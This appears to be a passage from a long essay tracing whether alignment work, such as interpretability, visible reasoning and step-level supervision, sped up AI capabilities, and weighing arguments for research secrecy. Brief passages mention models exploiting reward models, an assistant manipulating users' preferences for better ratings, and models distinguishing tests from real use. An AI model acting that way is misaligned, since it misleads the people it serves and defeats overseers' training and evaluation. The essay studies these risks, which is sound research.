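Developers have since used this family of designs in much larger models. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that large hybrid models now include layers such as Mamba-2, a faster-training successor to Mamba, and Gated DeltaNet, a related design. It cites 2025 reports from the chip company NVIDIA, the Chinese technology company Tencent and the team behind the Chinese model Kimi, among others. According to the paper, these hybrids match pure Transformers and are much more efficient. Gu and Dao, its senior authors, have an interest in their approach succeeding,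 but they still call the Transformer the industry standard.

Efficiency matters more now than when H3 appeared, because reasoning models and teams of agents generate very long texts. A Transformer's memory use grows with every token it generates, while a state-space layer's stays the same. So the claim that no advance inspired by interpretability had survived scaling, which was reasonable in 2023, now looks too strong. Although neither H3 nor Hyena became standard, layers from the same family have survived.

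### How much the designers owed to induction heads

Tracing the hybrid architectures of 2025 back to Anthropic's paper overstates their connection to it, because each generation of architectures also drew on other work.

| Step | Evidence for the link | Other sources of the design | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads to H3 | The designers cited the finding for their tests and said such research informed the layer | HiPPO, S4, linear attention and a recall test from 2016 | Strong for the choice of tests, moderate for the layer |
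| Induction heads to Hyena | Interpretability research guided the tests, and H3 is a special case of Hyena | Signal processing and fast matrix methods | Moderate |
| Induction heads to Mamba | Induction was one of two motivating tests, and the block simplifies H3's | S4, gates from older recurrent networks and new software for chips | Moderate for the tests, weak for the main idea |
| Mamba to the hybrids | Some hybrids use Mamba-2 layers | Attention, and Gated DeltaNet's separate ancestry | Strong where a model uses Mamba-2 |
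| Induction heads to the hybrids | Only through the steps above | All of the above | Weak |

Mamba's main idea has a long history. Gu and Dao showed that the equation with g_t is the same kind of gate that recurrent networks such as the LSTM had used for decades. They also noted that researchers had tried a limited form of input-dependent updating in a state-space model in 2020, two years before the Anthropic paper. Slow training held the idea back, because changing the update rule at each step rules out the usual shortcut. Gu and Dao solved this by keeping the state in the fastest part of a chip's memory and reorganising the calculation so the chip could do many steps in parallel. They did not need to know about induction heads to do this. Gated DeltaNet likewise builds on a 2021 paper by Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

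The newest design depends on induction heads even less. Lahoti and colleagues derived Mamba-3's three main changes from the theory of state-space models. One is a more accurate way of turning a continuous equation into separate steps. With some added constants, it could replace the short filter that mixes neighbouring tokens in earlier designs. Researchers had thought this filter might be essential. Gu and Dao identify it with H3's delay, the part that most resembled an induction head.

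Another change lets the state rotate. A model can then turn its state by 180 degrees at each 1 in a string and tell from its final position whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Mamba-2 did no better than random guessing on tests of this kind. Like Fu and colleagues, Lahoti and colleagues used small artificial tasks to find weaknesses, but they took theirs from mathematical research on what such models can compute. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best version of Mamba-3 scored 2.2 percentage points higher than a Transformer on a set of language tests.

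If Anthropic had withheld its paper, designers would still have known that state-space models were bad at language, and they would have had a recall test to investigate why. They might have taken longer to see which test mattered. The delay would probably have been months, for a family of designs that mostly makes models cheaper to run. Hyena used 20% less computation in training, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. With the six-month doubling time assumed earlier, this would have saved 6 × log₂(1.25) months, or a little under two, if every leading laboratory had adopted Hyena at once and nobody would otherwise have found an equally good method. Neither condition held, and interpretability was only partly responsible for Hyena, so the real effect was much smaller.

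Still, a purely descriptive finding from safety research influenced the design of a new architecture within nine months, whereas Soares had worried about consequences that might take five or ten years to appear. Interpretability researchers study the same networks that engineers are trying to improve, so engineers can use their results much sooner than they could use a theory of idealised agents. Studying these networks also makes the results useful for alignment, and an institute that withheld them would have hindered the people trying to check whether current models are safe.

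## Step-by-step reasoning and the checking of each step

Reading a network's reasoning in plain English would be easier than reconstructing it from the network's internal numbers, and by 2021 many alignment researchers had plans that relied on AI systems writing their thoughts down. Today's reasoning models write out their working. If alignment researchers helped bring that about, they advanced AI capabilities more, as a side effect, than they did with any new architecture. MIRI had an early project of this kind and at first tried to keep the work private.

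### The Visible Thoughts Project

On 29 November 2021, MIRI (2021) offered up to $1.2 million for stories written as transcripts of a text adventure game, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Writers had to add notes on the dungeon master's thinking, such as where the tension in the plot lay. An AI system's operators would see these notes, but the player would not.

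MIRI wanted to train a language model to write notes for a story before writing the story itself. In MIRI's example, a student at a magical academy hears a shout on the way to breakfast. In the notes, a fire mage has found a zombie and is about to attack it, and the student's roommate knows the mage's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate then says he hopes nobody is about to set the academy on fire. If operators changed a note and the story changed to match, they would have some evidence that the notes shaped the output.

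MIRI hypothesised that visible thoughts would make models more understandable, "and perhaps also more capable, though this is not the goal". Soares found it plausible that the training would produce more coherent stories and that the technique might generalise. MIRI's policy was to try such projects privately first, and only if the benefits for alignment outweighed the likely boost to capabilities. It tried this one privately in mid-2021, but the work went too slowly. MIRI then opened the project, partly because others were publishing related results and partly because it expected only modest gains in capabilities.

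The plan called for about 100 stories of roughly 300,000 words each, which MIRI estimated would take 20 years of skilled authors' time. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten, or about $20 a step, and $1 million for the next hundred. By January 2022 it had one partial story that met its standard. It later cut the rate for new stories to $10 a step, and in October 2023 it stopped recruiting writers. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the project. MIRI had hoped to get a useful dataset and to find somebody who could build an organisation to produce it, and "neither hope played out". Machine learning had also advanced while the project ran.

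### Chain-of-thought prompting

Two months after MIRI's announcement, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022) showed how to get visible reasoning from existing models with hardly any writing. The prompt contained eight worked examples. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. As well as giving the answer, 11, the example explained that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then wrote out its own steps for the next problem. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems.

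The researchers also tested why the method worked. Results barely changed when a model printed a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no words, or when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. The written steps therefore seemed to contribute to the result, as MIRI had wanted its notes to do. But the method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps.

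Wei and colleagues shared one of MIRI's motives, since they also thought that a chain of thought would offer a view into a model's behaviour. But they traced their method to other work, and they do not mention MIRI in their main discussion of earlier research. Ling and colleagues had used written explanations to solve algebra problems in 2017. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had trained language models on worked solutions in October 2021. Nye and colleagues had trained models to write down the intermediate results of a computer program in what they called a scratchpad. The scratchpad paper came out within days of MIRI's announcement, too soon for its experiments to have been a response.

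Some players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, had found the trick even earlier. In 2020, they noticed that a character did better at arithmetic when they asked it to explain each step. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell described similar prompts in a 2021 paper. Wei and colleagues cite that paper for a different point, that results vary with the examples in the prompt, so the citation is weak evidence that they got the idea there.

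MIRI can't have taken its idea from Google's paper, since it was already working on the project in mid-2021. It modelled its stories on AI Dungeon, so it might have learned something from the game's players, but there is no record of that. Most likely, several groups had the same idea because GPT-3 made it easy to try.

Of the ideas that MIRI is known to have kept private, this one came closest to something that later made AI more capable. Soares saw that it might, although he underestimated by how much. This is a point in favour of MIRI's judgement, but it doesn't show that the secrecy achieved anything. In the first section's calculation, p was high and q was close to zero, because other people already had the idea and were publishing it.

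### Right answers for wrong reasons

Once a model writes out its steps, a trainer can check each step as well as the final answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in each number. It gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, so the model gets full marks for 16/64 and becomes more likely to cross out digits again. Process supervision grades each step, so it penalises the crossing-out.

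Alignment researchers worried about more serious shortcuts than this. A system rewarded for good results may learn methods that nobody would approve of, if the results look good. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research nonprofit, argued in an April 2022 essay that developers should supervise the process rather than the results.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind credited that essay and tested the idea in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They worried, among other things, that an assistant could get better ratings by changing what its users want. If people judge each action separately, the assistant gains nothing from a later change in their preferences, so training does not encourage it to cause one.

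Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K problems. For outcome supervision, the researchers had the model attempt each problem 96 times, trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people. They also trained reward models on either final answers or human judgements of nearly 10,000 separate steps, and used them to choose among 96 solutions to each test problem. When they used no reward model, they took the most common answer. People then looked for mistakes in the working behind a sample of each system's correct answers.

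| Model trained on | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

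The two kinds of supervision led to similar accuracy on final answers, but the models trained on final answers more often reached a correct answer through a wrong step. One of them, asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day, wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12. The figures in the last column are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if only one did.

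The reward model trained only on final answers matched the human judgements of each step 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the model could spot a bad step more easily than it could work out the answer. They warned that this might be peculiar to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. In other areas, bad behaviour such as manipulating a user may be what produces a good result.

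### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

Six months later, OpenAI researchers found a much clearer advantage for process supervision. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used models based on GPT-4 and a harder set of competition problems called MATH. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. From these labels, a reward model learned to estimate the chance that each step was correct. It scored a whole solution by multiplying the chances together:

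score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

A solution with three steps, each with a 0.97 chance of being correct, scores 0.91. If the chances are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40, it scores only 0.37, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

The language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. Its pick was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 solutions to each, the reward model scored 72.9%. On the same questions, a reward model trained on final answers scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

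This comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of feedback, using their best reward model in place of human labellers. Step-by-step feedback still gave better results. They thought DeepMind had seen little difference in final answers because it had collected far fewer labels.

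Like the DeepMind group, Lightman and colleagues gave safety reasons for their work. Process supervision encourages reasoning that people can follow, and it directly rewards a method that people endorse. Safety measures often make a model perform worse, an effect known as an alignment tax, which may discourage companies from adopting them. Lightman and colleagues reported that process supervision improved performance, which they called a "negative alignment tax", and hoped that this would lead more developers to use it. They also released all their labels. A negative alignment tax is much the same thing as a capabilities externality, which MIRI treated as a reason for caution in its policy but OpenAI's researchers presented as an advantage.

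But Lightman and colleagues had found a better way to choose among a model's solutions, and they deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote them. OpenAI still had to find out how to train a model to reason better, and it has published much less about that.

### The origins of o1

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. It averaged 74% on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say what the training rewarded.

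Some of the same people worked on the 2023 paper and on o1. Hunter Lightman, the paper's first author, was on the o1 research team, according to the title of Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman and colleagues thanked Giambattista Parascandolo for helping to prepare their training text, and he was introduced at an OpenAI event as "instrumental" in developing o1. They also thanked Daniel Selsam, who later led a team whose work contributed to o1.

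These links show that OpenAI kept the people and their expertise, but not that it did the research out of concern for safety. Lightman belonged to MathGen, a team that TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* (2025) described as instrumental to OpenAI's work on reasoning models. He told TechCrunch that in its early days the team was trying to make models better at mathematical reasoning. OpenAI would probably have funded that even if nobody had cared about alignment.

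The technical clues are ambiguous too. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score to 93% by generating 1,000 solutions to each problem and ranking them with a "learned scoring function". Lightman and colleagues had ranked solutions in the same way, but OpenAI did not say whether the new function scored each step. It did say that it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users, because it wanted to monitor the chain for signs of manipulation. This does not rule out process supervision, since rewarding correct algebra is different from training the chain to comply or please. But the safety argument had become more complicated. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues saw reasoning that people endorse as something to reward, while OpenAI now feared that some kinds of training would stop the chain from showing what the model was really doing.

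Two other accounts of o1's origins do not depend on process supervision. Sequoia Capital presented o1 as a combination of language models and the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called it an extension of the "think step by step" prompts that people had been using for two years.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt at step rewards

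The Chinese company DeepSeek was much more open about its own reasoning model, R1. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it described a first version, R1-Zero, that earned rewards only for getting the right final answer and for setting out its response in the required format. The model attempted each question 16 times, and the training algorithm compared the attempts with each other:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / standard deviation of r,

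where r_i is the reward for attempt i, and a positive A_i makes that attempt more likely in future. Suppose four attempts are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Nobody checks the steps. During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to question its own working, often with the word "wait".

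DeepSeek had also tried step-level rewards. It cited the DeepMind and OpenAI papers and called their method reasonable, but ran into three problems. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning. It was also hard to judge whether a step was correct, because automatic labels could be poor and human labels were too slow to collect on a large scale. And the model learned to exploit the reward model, which then needed retraining. Like Lightman and colleagues, DeepSeek found that these reward models were good at ranking finished answers, but it judged them not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It added that its failure did not prove the approach could never work.

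The technique that safety researchers had recommended did not work for R1, and trying it may even have slowed DeepSeek down. The method that worked is closer to the outcome-only training in the DeepMind experiment, which Uesato and colleagues had taken from earlier work by Zelikman and colleagues. The DeepMind group had also predicted roughly when each method would be useful. They recommended outcome supervision where the result can be checked reliably and completely, and process supervision elsewhere.

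However, OpenAI's o1 announcement had already shown that reinforcement learning on chains of thought was worth trying, and the web pages in DeepSeek's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. To see whether R1-Zero might have copied its reasoning from such text, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on a small model released before o1. That model also learned to reason, and it did significantly better than GPT-4o. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw chains of thought, partly for competitive advantage, but the announcement had revealed the most useful fact, as with GPT-3, and four months later DeepSeek had a model that performed about as well on reasoning tasks.

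R1-Zero, which was rewarded only for its answers, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, making its reasoning harder to read. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the final R1 more readable but slightly lowered its performance. That loss is a small alignment tax on the visible thoughts MIRI had wanted.

### Step rewards since R1

Researchers have kept working on step-level rewards, mostly by looking for cheaper labels. One method is to have a model finish a solution several times from the same point and score the steps so far by how often the model reaches the right answer. In an example from *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), three successes out of five give a score of 0.6. *MM-PRM* (2025) labels steps automatically in mathematics problems that include images, and describes tree search, which explores many possible continuations,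 as the most effective recent way to produce the labels. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) highlights rStar-Math, which learns which of two lines of reasoning is more promising and uses this to guide its search.

These methods avoid most of the labelling cost, but a model can still learn to exploit the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it may learn to write incorrect steps that the reward model scores highly. The guide concludes that mathematics and programming don't need step rewards, because a program can check the result, but that rewarding only the outcome may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. Step-level scoring is therefore still used in research and is useful for search and ranking, but the best-documented recipe for training a reasoning model doesn't use it. The leading American laboratories may do something different,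 but they have not published enough detail to tell.

### What OpenAI would have to disclose

Citations connect Ought's essay to the DeepMind experiment and both to the 2023 OpenAI paper, and several people involved in that paper later worked on o1. There is no comparable evidence that the Visible Thoughts Project influenced any reasoning model. The project resembles this work only in that MIRI also wanted to train a model to write down its thoughts, and MIRI never began the training.

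To settle whether process supervision helped produce o1, OpenAI would have to disclose what it rewarded at each stage of training and whether it used the 2023 labels or reward models to select training examples. That selection could have affected o1 even if the final training rewarded only answers. The best evidence would be a comparison of two versions of o1, one trained with step-level feedback and one without. Internal proposals from 2022 and 2023 could show whether OpenAI funded the research to make its models safer or just better at mathematics.

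Even if step-level feedback was important to o1, alignment researchers may not have sped up the arrival of reasoning models by much. DeepSeek built one without such feedback, so OpenAI probably could have too.

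## The argument that the ideas worth hiding are still to come

The most dangerous idea in AI could be one that nobody has had yet, and the success of scaling doesn't rule this out. If human-level AI needs a further insight, the methods that improved language models were never the important ideas to hide, and an alignment researcher might still discover the important one. A few people have argued for more secrecy than most of the field practises, partly on these grounds. The record since 2018 can't settle whether they are right, so the question depends on the strength of their reasons. AI systems that do research themselves have recently strengthened or weakened some of those reasons.

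### Leake's plea and Conjecture's rules

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake asked people on LessWrong to stop publishing ideas, insights and research about AI. Leake argued that people need to learn to align a superintelligence before others learn to build one, so a result is worth publishing only if it helps alignment more than capabilities. Leake thought such results were very rare because far more people work on capabilities, they have far more money, and they can use almost any insight into how models work. Leake also argued that building an aligned system is a much more specific goal than building a capable one.

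Leake thought an idea could do harm even if its effect was small or it was already public. Drawing attention to a known idea can spread it further. Leake wanted trusted researchers to share their work privately, but admitted that nobody had set up a way to do this, and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime.

This comparison leaves out how soon each group would have found the idea anyway. Suppose an insight saves six months of work in both fields. If capabilities researchers would have found it within two months, publishing it brings AGI at most two months closer. Alignment researchers are fewer and might not have found it for years, so they could save the full six months. Leake suggested that alignment researchers may be better at working out what they need on their own, but gave no evidence.

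Conjecture had earlier adopted a more workable version of the same caution. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorts projects into secret, private and public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while a private one can be shared with particular groups, such as another safety organisation. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts out secret. Conjecture justified the policy by calculating how likely a group is to keep its secrets. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^30, or 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%.

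Conjecture wanted to hide new ways to train networks faster, and even its interest in a technique that was already public. It let employees say that they were working on something secret, a compromise that MIRI could have adopted in the years Jessica Taylor described. It also accepted that nearly all ideas are useful only if people share them. The policy is clear about who decides whether an idea is dangerous, but it gives them only a short list of examples to guide that judgment. Conjecture planned to review the rules every quarter, so they may have changed since 2022.

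### Soares and serial time

Many alignment researchers argue that work which also advances AI capabilities is justified if it helps alignment more. In 2022 Soares argued that most such work does more harm than good, because it shortens the time left for alignment research that adding researchers can't speed up.

In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that researchers can work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four chunks that each take 25 years however many people help, because the steps within a chunk must be done in order. Forty researchers could finish in 25 years, with four on the long chunks and 36 on the rest, and 4,000 researchers would take just as long.

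Suppose AGI is 26 years away, which gives alignment researchers one year more than they need. If somebody publishes work that completes all 900 of the parallel person-years but brings AGI two years closer, the long chunks will be unfinished when AGI arrives in 24 years. Publishing that work is therefore fatal, even though it looks very good when measured in person-years.

Soares thought studying the behaviour of existing models was mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds was mostly serial. He pointed to general relativity, which he doubted anyone could have reached without years of solitary thought, and to fields that advanced only when a new generation grew up with better concepts.

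The example depends heavily on AGI being 26 years away. A two-year speed-up makes no difference if AGI is 40 years away, because 38 years is still enough, or if it is ten years away, because the work would not have been finished anyway. The speed-up matters only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If every date in the next 50 years is equally likely, the chance of that is 2/50, or 4%. For a speed-up of one week, the chance of a fatal difference is about one in 2,600. These are still serious risks if the result is human extinction, but the risk depends on the size of the speed-up, and most published alignment work has probably caused a very small one.

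Soares's expectations also weaken the model as a case for secrecy. In 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years to AGI. If alignment needs 25 serial years, gaining a few weeks through silence would not have helped, and the better response is to seek a much longer delay, which is roughly what MIRI did when it turned to policy.

He made a partial exception for theoretical work like agent foundations, which might also advance capabilities but which he thought would make the serial progress that alignment needed. He supported it as long as researchers didn't publish large advances that were especially likely to bring AGI closer. He added that unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to shorten timelines, but would probably shorten them by more if it did, since nobody else is about to have the same idea. This is the rare case that could dominate the average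 in the first section's calculation.

### The missing idea

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the algorithms of the brain, has given the most detailed account of what such an idea might be. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which language models lack. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit in a rather small genome and had little time to evolve after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Much of human intelligence seems to come from the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, and nobody knows how the cortex works.

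Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually find a comparable learning algorithm, and that it will need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system, using a thousandth of the computation that went into the largest language models of 2022. He also thinks that getting from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years.

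If Byrnes is right, the case for secrecy is much stronger than the history of language models suggests. An insight into scaling was useful only to the few organisations that could afford a large training run. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of people and groups could use the new algorithm, so publishing it would make its use nearly impossible to control through negotiation or regulation.

A commenter on the post replied that people would probably find a weak version of the algorithm first and run it on a huge amount of hardware, perhaps combined with language models. In that case, large companies would be using the method more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter added that the core of modern language models can be explained in about 30 pages, but that getting from that core to current systems took many years of work. A simple idea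 may therefore need much development, in which case revealing it early would do less harm than Byrnes fears.

His view is hard but not impossible to test. He doesn't expect language models to ever be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If they do, he will lose one of his main reasons for expecting a different kind of AI.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped lead OpenAI's turn to scaling, made a milder claim in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and thought the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. He was especially interested in why people generalise so much better than models do. He had ideas about this but declined to explain them, saying that researchers no longer discuss all machine-learning ideas freely.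 He runs a company that competes with other laboratories, so commercial interest explains his silence at least as well as concern for safety does.

Byrnes still holds his view. In July 2026 he published posts with titles such as "RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI", and added a note to his 2025 essay defending its argument. One reader's takeaway from *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) was that a model learns something from every token it imitates, whereas reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach it anything new. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) covers brain-like AI as a "qualitatively different next-generation AI", among other topics. Sutskever's remarks are a year old, and the research results of autumn 2026 might since have changed his mind in either direction.

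### Waiting for somebody else to publish

Byrnes sometimes refuses to tell other alignment researchers how he thinks people will build AGI. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), he explains that all his opinions on the subject "are either wrong or infohazards". If they are wrong, nobody loses much by not hearing them. If they are right, somebody will publish them sooner or later, and alignment researchers can start using them then. In the meantime, they can work on problems that don't depend on the answer, or prepare for several possible answers.

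This policy is more attractive than Leake's because it gives up less. It shares a premise with Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF, that other people would have found the idea anyway. Christiano inferred from this that publishing does little harm, while Byrnes infers that withholding does little harm. Both inferences are sound if others would find the idea soon, but then the decision hardly matters. If others would take five years, publishing could bring AGI years closer, but withholding could also deprive alignment researchers of five years of serial work. Byrnes's policy is best when there is plenty of other useful work to do, and worst when alignment depends on the withheld idea.

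He also accepts that secrecy would become a problem near the end. In *Foom & Doom 1* he writes that if word of the new algorithm gets out, progress will be too fast for anyone to use the time. If the algorithm stays secret, he writes, there can be no public assessment of the risk and no widespread alignment research on the new systems.

### Would anybody notice the idea?

Even some people who expect a new kind of AI think somebody has probably already proposed the key idea in public. They think it hasn't caught on because nobody has made it work, or because it sounds implausible or is badly explained. If so, one more unknown researcher proposing it would have little effect.

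Several readers replied to Leake that ideas which improve AI a great deal are hard to find. They said capabilities researchers already have more suggestions than they can try, but don't know which ones are correct. Researchers outside the leading laboratories can also easily overestimate their own insights, because they don't know what those laboratories have already tried.

This is a good reason for most people to worry less. It applies less well to anyone whom capabilities researchers take seriously or who publishes working code. Such a person can draw attention to one idea among thousands, which is why Conjecture wanted to hide its interest in published techniques. A successful demonstration is therefore the evidence that matters most, and a secrecy rule that covers demonstrations would leave researchers free to discuss nearly everything else.

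Waiting for a demonstration could still mean acting too late if Byrnes is right that a correct piece of brain theory may do nothing impressive until the other pieces are in place. But such a piece is hard for even its discoverer to recognise, so a secrecy policy would have to cover a very large amount of neuroscience to be sure of including it.

### What the fear does to the field

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) argues that such fears were paralysing alignment research. Almost anything connected with AI might indirectly speed it up, so people who take the worry seriously can always find a reason not to act. They avoid jobs at AI companies, keep their results from people who build powerful systems, and stop talking freely to each other. It also argues that anyone who works out how to align a general intelligence will have to understand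 how to build one, so researchers who avoid every subject with implications for capabilities will avoid the subjects most likely to produce progress.

Holding back disadvantages only people who care about the danger, since nobody else is doing it. If they leave AI companies, those companies will still exist but will have fewer employees who want to hire alignment researchers. If they leave the field altogether, governments will hear from fewer AI experts who think the risk is real.

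The author supported this with quotations from prominent people who advised caution, including Soares, and from Thomas Kwa, who thought his own team had been too secretive. The quotations show that the advice was common, but not how much research people dropped or kept private because of it. Alignment researchers at the large laboratories published a great deal in the same period, so "paralysed" seems too strong for the field as a whole. The advice may have had more effect on newcomers, who have less confidence in their own judgement and no colleagues to show their work to in private.

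Newcomers would also lose the most from Leake's private channels. A group of trusted researchers can't invite people it has never heard of, and outsiders can't become known by building on work they aren't allowed to read. Members would also have trouble learning from their mistakes, because a person who wrongly keeps an idea secret seldom finds out it was harmless.

The first commenter on the post, apparently Byrnes, agreed that these costs were real and argued for deciding case by case. The commenter found this "super annoying and stressful" and never expected to know whether the decisions were right, but still preferred it to a blanket policy. The original author answered that people should stop treating faster progress as a separate harm and ask only what reduces the risk. The two positions are the same in principle, since more time is useful only because it reduces risk, but they lead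 to different habits because an author can imagine the harm from a particular paper much more easily than the benefit to a stranger who might read it.

### Sharing what models can do

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, defended openness about a different sort of information, namely the results of tests of what existing models can do, especially when they act as agents that plan and use tools. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such results were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

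His main reason was that people who underestimate a model take too few precautions. A laboratory might protect the model badly against theft, or wrongly assume that it can't distinguish a test from real use. Governments also react to what AI can do. He thought outsiders had much more to learn from the results than did the researchers who worked with the models every day.

He thought the harm was small partly because of the overhang argument he had used to defend RLHF, which he now quantified. He guessed that speeding up AI by a day through better agents would slow it down by half a day later, when an extra day would be worth about twice as much as now. On those figures, the later gain cancels out the loss. He considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days of later slowdown plausible, so the net result could range from losing a full day to gaining the equivalent of 0.8 of a present day.

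GPT-3 is a counterexample to part of this, because its test results encouraged rivals to invest. Christiano's argument is more convincing for 2023 and later, when the companies with the most money were already spending it as fast as they could. The same reasoning would lead to the opposite conclusion for a new kind of AI that few people had noticed, such as a brain-like algorithm, because its first good test scores would give competitors the evidence they had lacked that it works.

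*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes a compromise for AI companies. The public would know what the latest systems can do, and scientists could do alignment research on them and criticise the companies' safety arguments, but terrorists would not have access to the models' weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. This would protect what is most directly dangerous while letting outsiders find mistakes. Separating weights from other information seems better than separating alignment from capabilities, because it is much easier to tell whether a file contains a model's weights than whether an idea will be useful to a rival in five years.

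### When AI does the research

AI systems that do research could weaken the case for secrecy or strengthen it, depending on whether they speed up rediscovery or engineering. Suppose other people would need 24 months to rediscover a withheld idea, and a laboratory would then need 12 months to turn it into a working system. The system is ready after 12 months if the discoverer publishes and after 36 if not, so secrecy delays it by 24 months. If AI makes rediscovery six times as fast, secrecy delays it by only four months. If AI instead makes only the engineering six times as fast, the delay is still 24 months, but a laboratory can turn a published idea into a working system in two months. Society then has very little time to react, and ideas that were once too difficult to build become worth hiding.

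Researchers could test this in machine learning by asking AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. They could then describe the human method to the same models and ask for a working version. Secrecy would still gain time if the models did much better with the description, but would achieve little if they did nearly as well without it.

The models might also fail even with the description, which would mean the idea is only part of what a laboratory needs. A test of one method would be weak evidence either way, because some ideas are much easier to rediscover than others.

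Recent results in mathematics suggest that AI may become good at rediscovery. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses 372 papers of AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI released in October. In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) also mentions a proof of the generalised version.

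In 2025, Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an idea that might be simple and still take people a very long time to find. The proof supports him in one respect, because generations of mathematicians missed it. But he also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, and that now looks much less likely. He had anticipated the objection that AI agents would find the new algorithm themselves, and disagreed with it. He added that he wasn't sure it mattered, because he was worried about what would happen after somebody found the algorithm. It does matter for secrecy, because a human discoverer who stays silent gains less time if a machine can find the idea by itself.

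A conjecture is an easier target than a new learning algorithm, however, because somebody has already stated the question exactly and a computer can check the answer. Machine learning has both advantages to a lesser degree. An experiment can show whether a method reduces the error, but it takes computing power and may mislead at a small scale. Alignment research has even less of an advantage, since no program can certify that somebody has found the right concept of a goal. AI may therefore shorten Soares's 25 serial years much less than it shortens the search for more capable systems, which would leave alignment researchers further behind.

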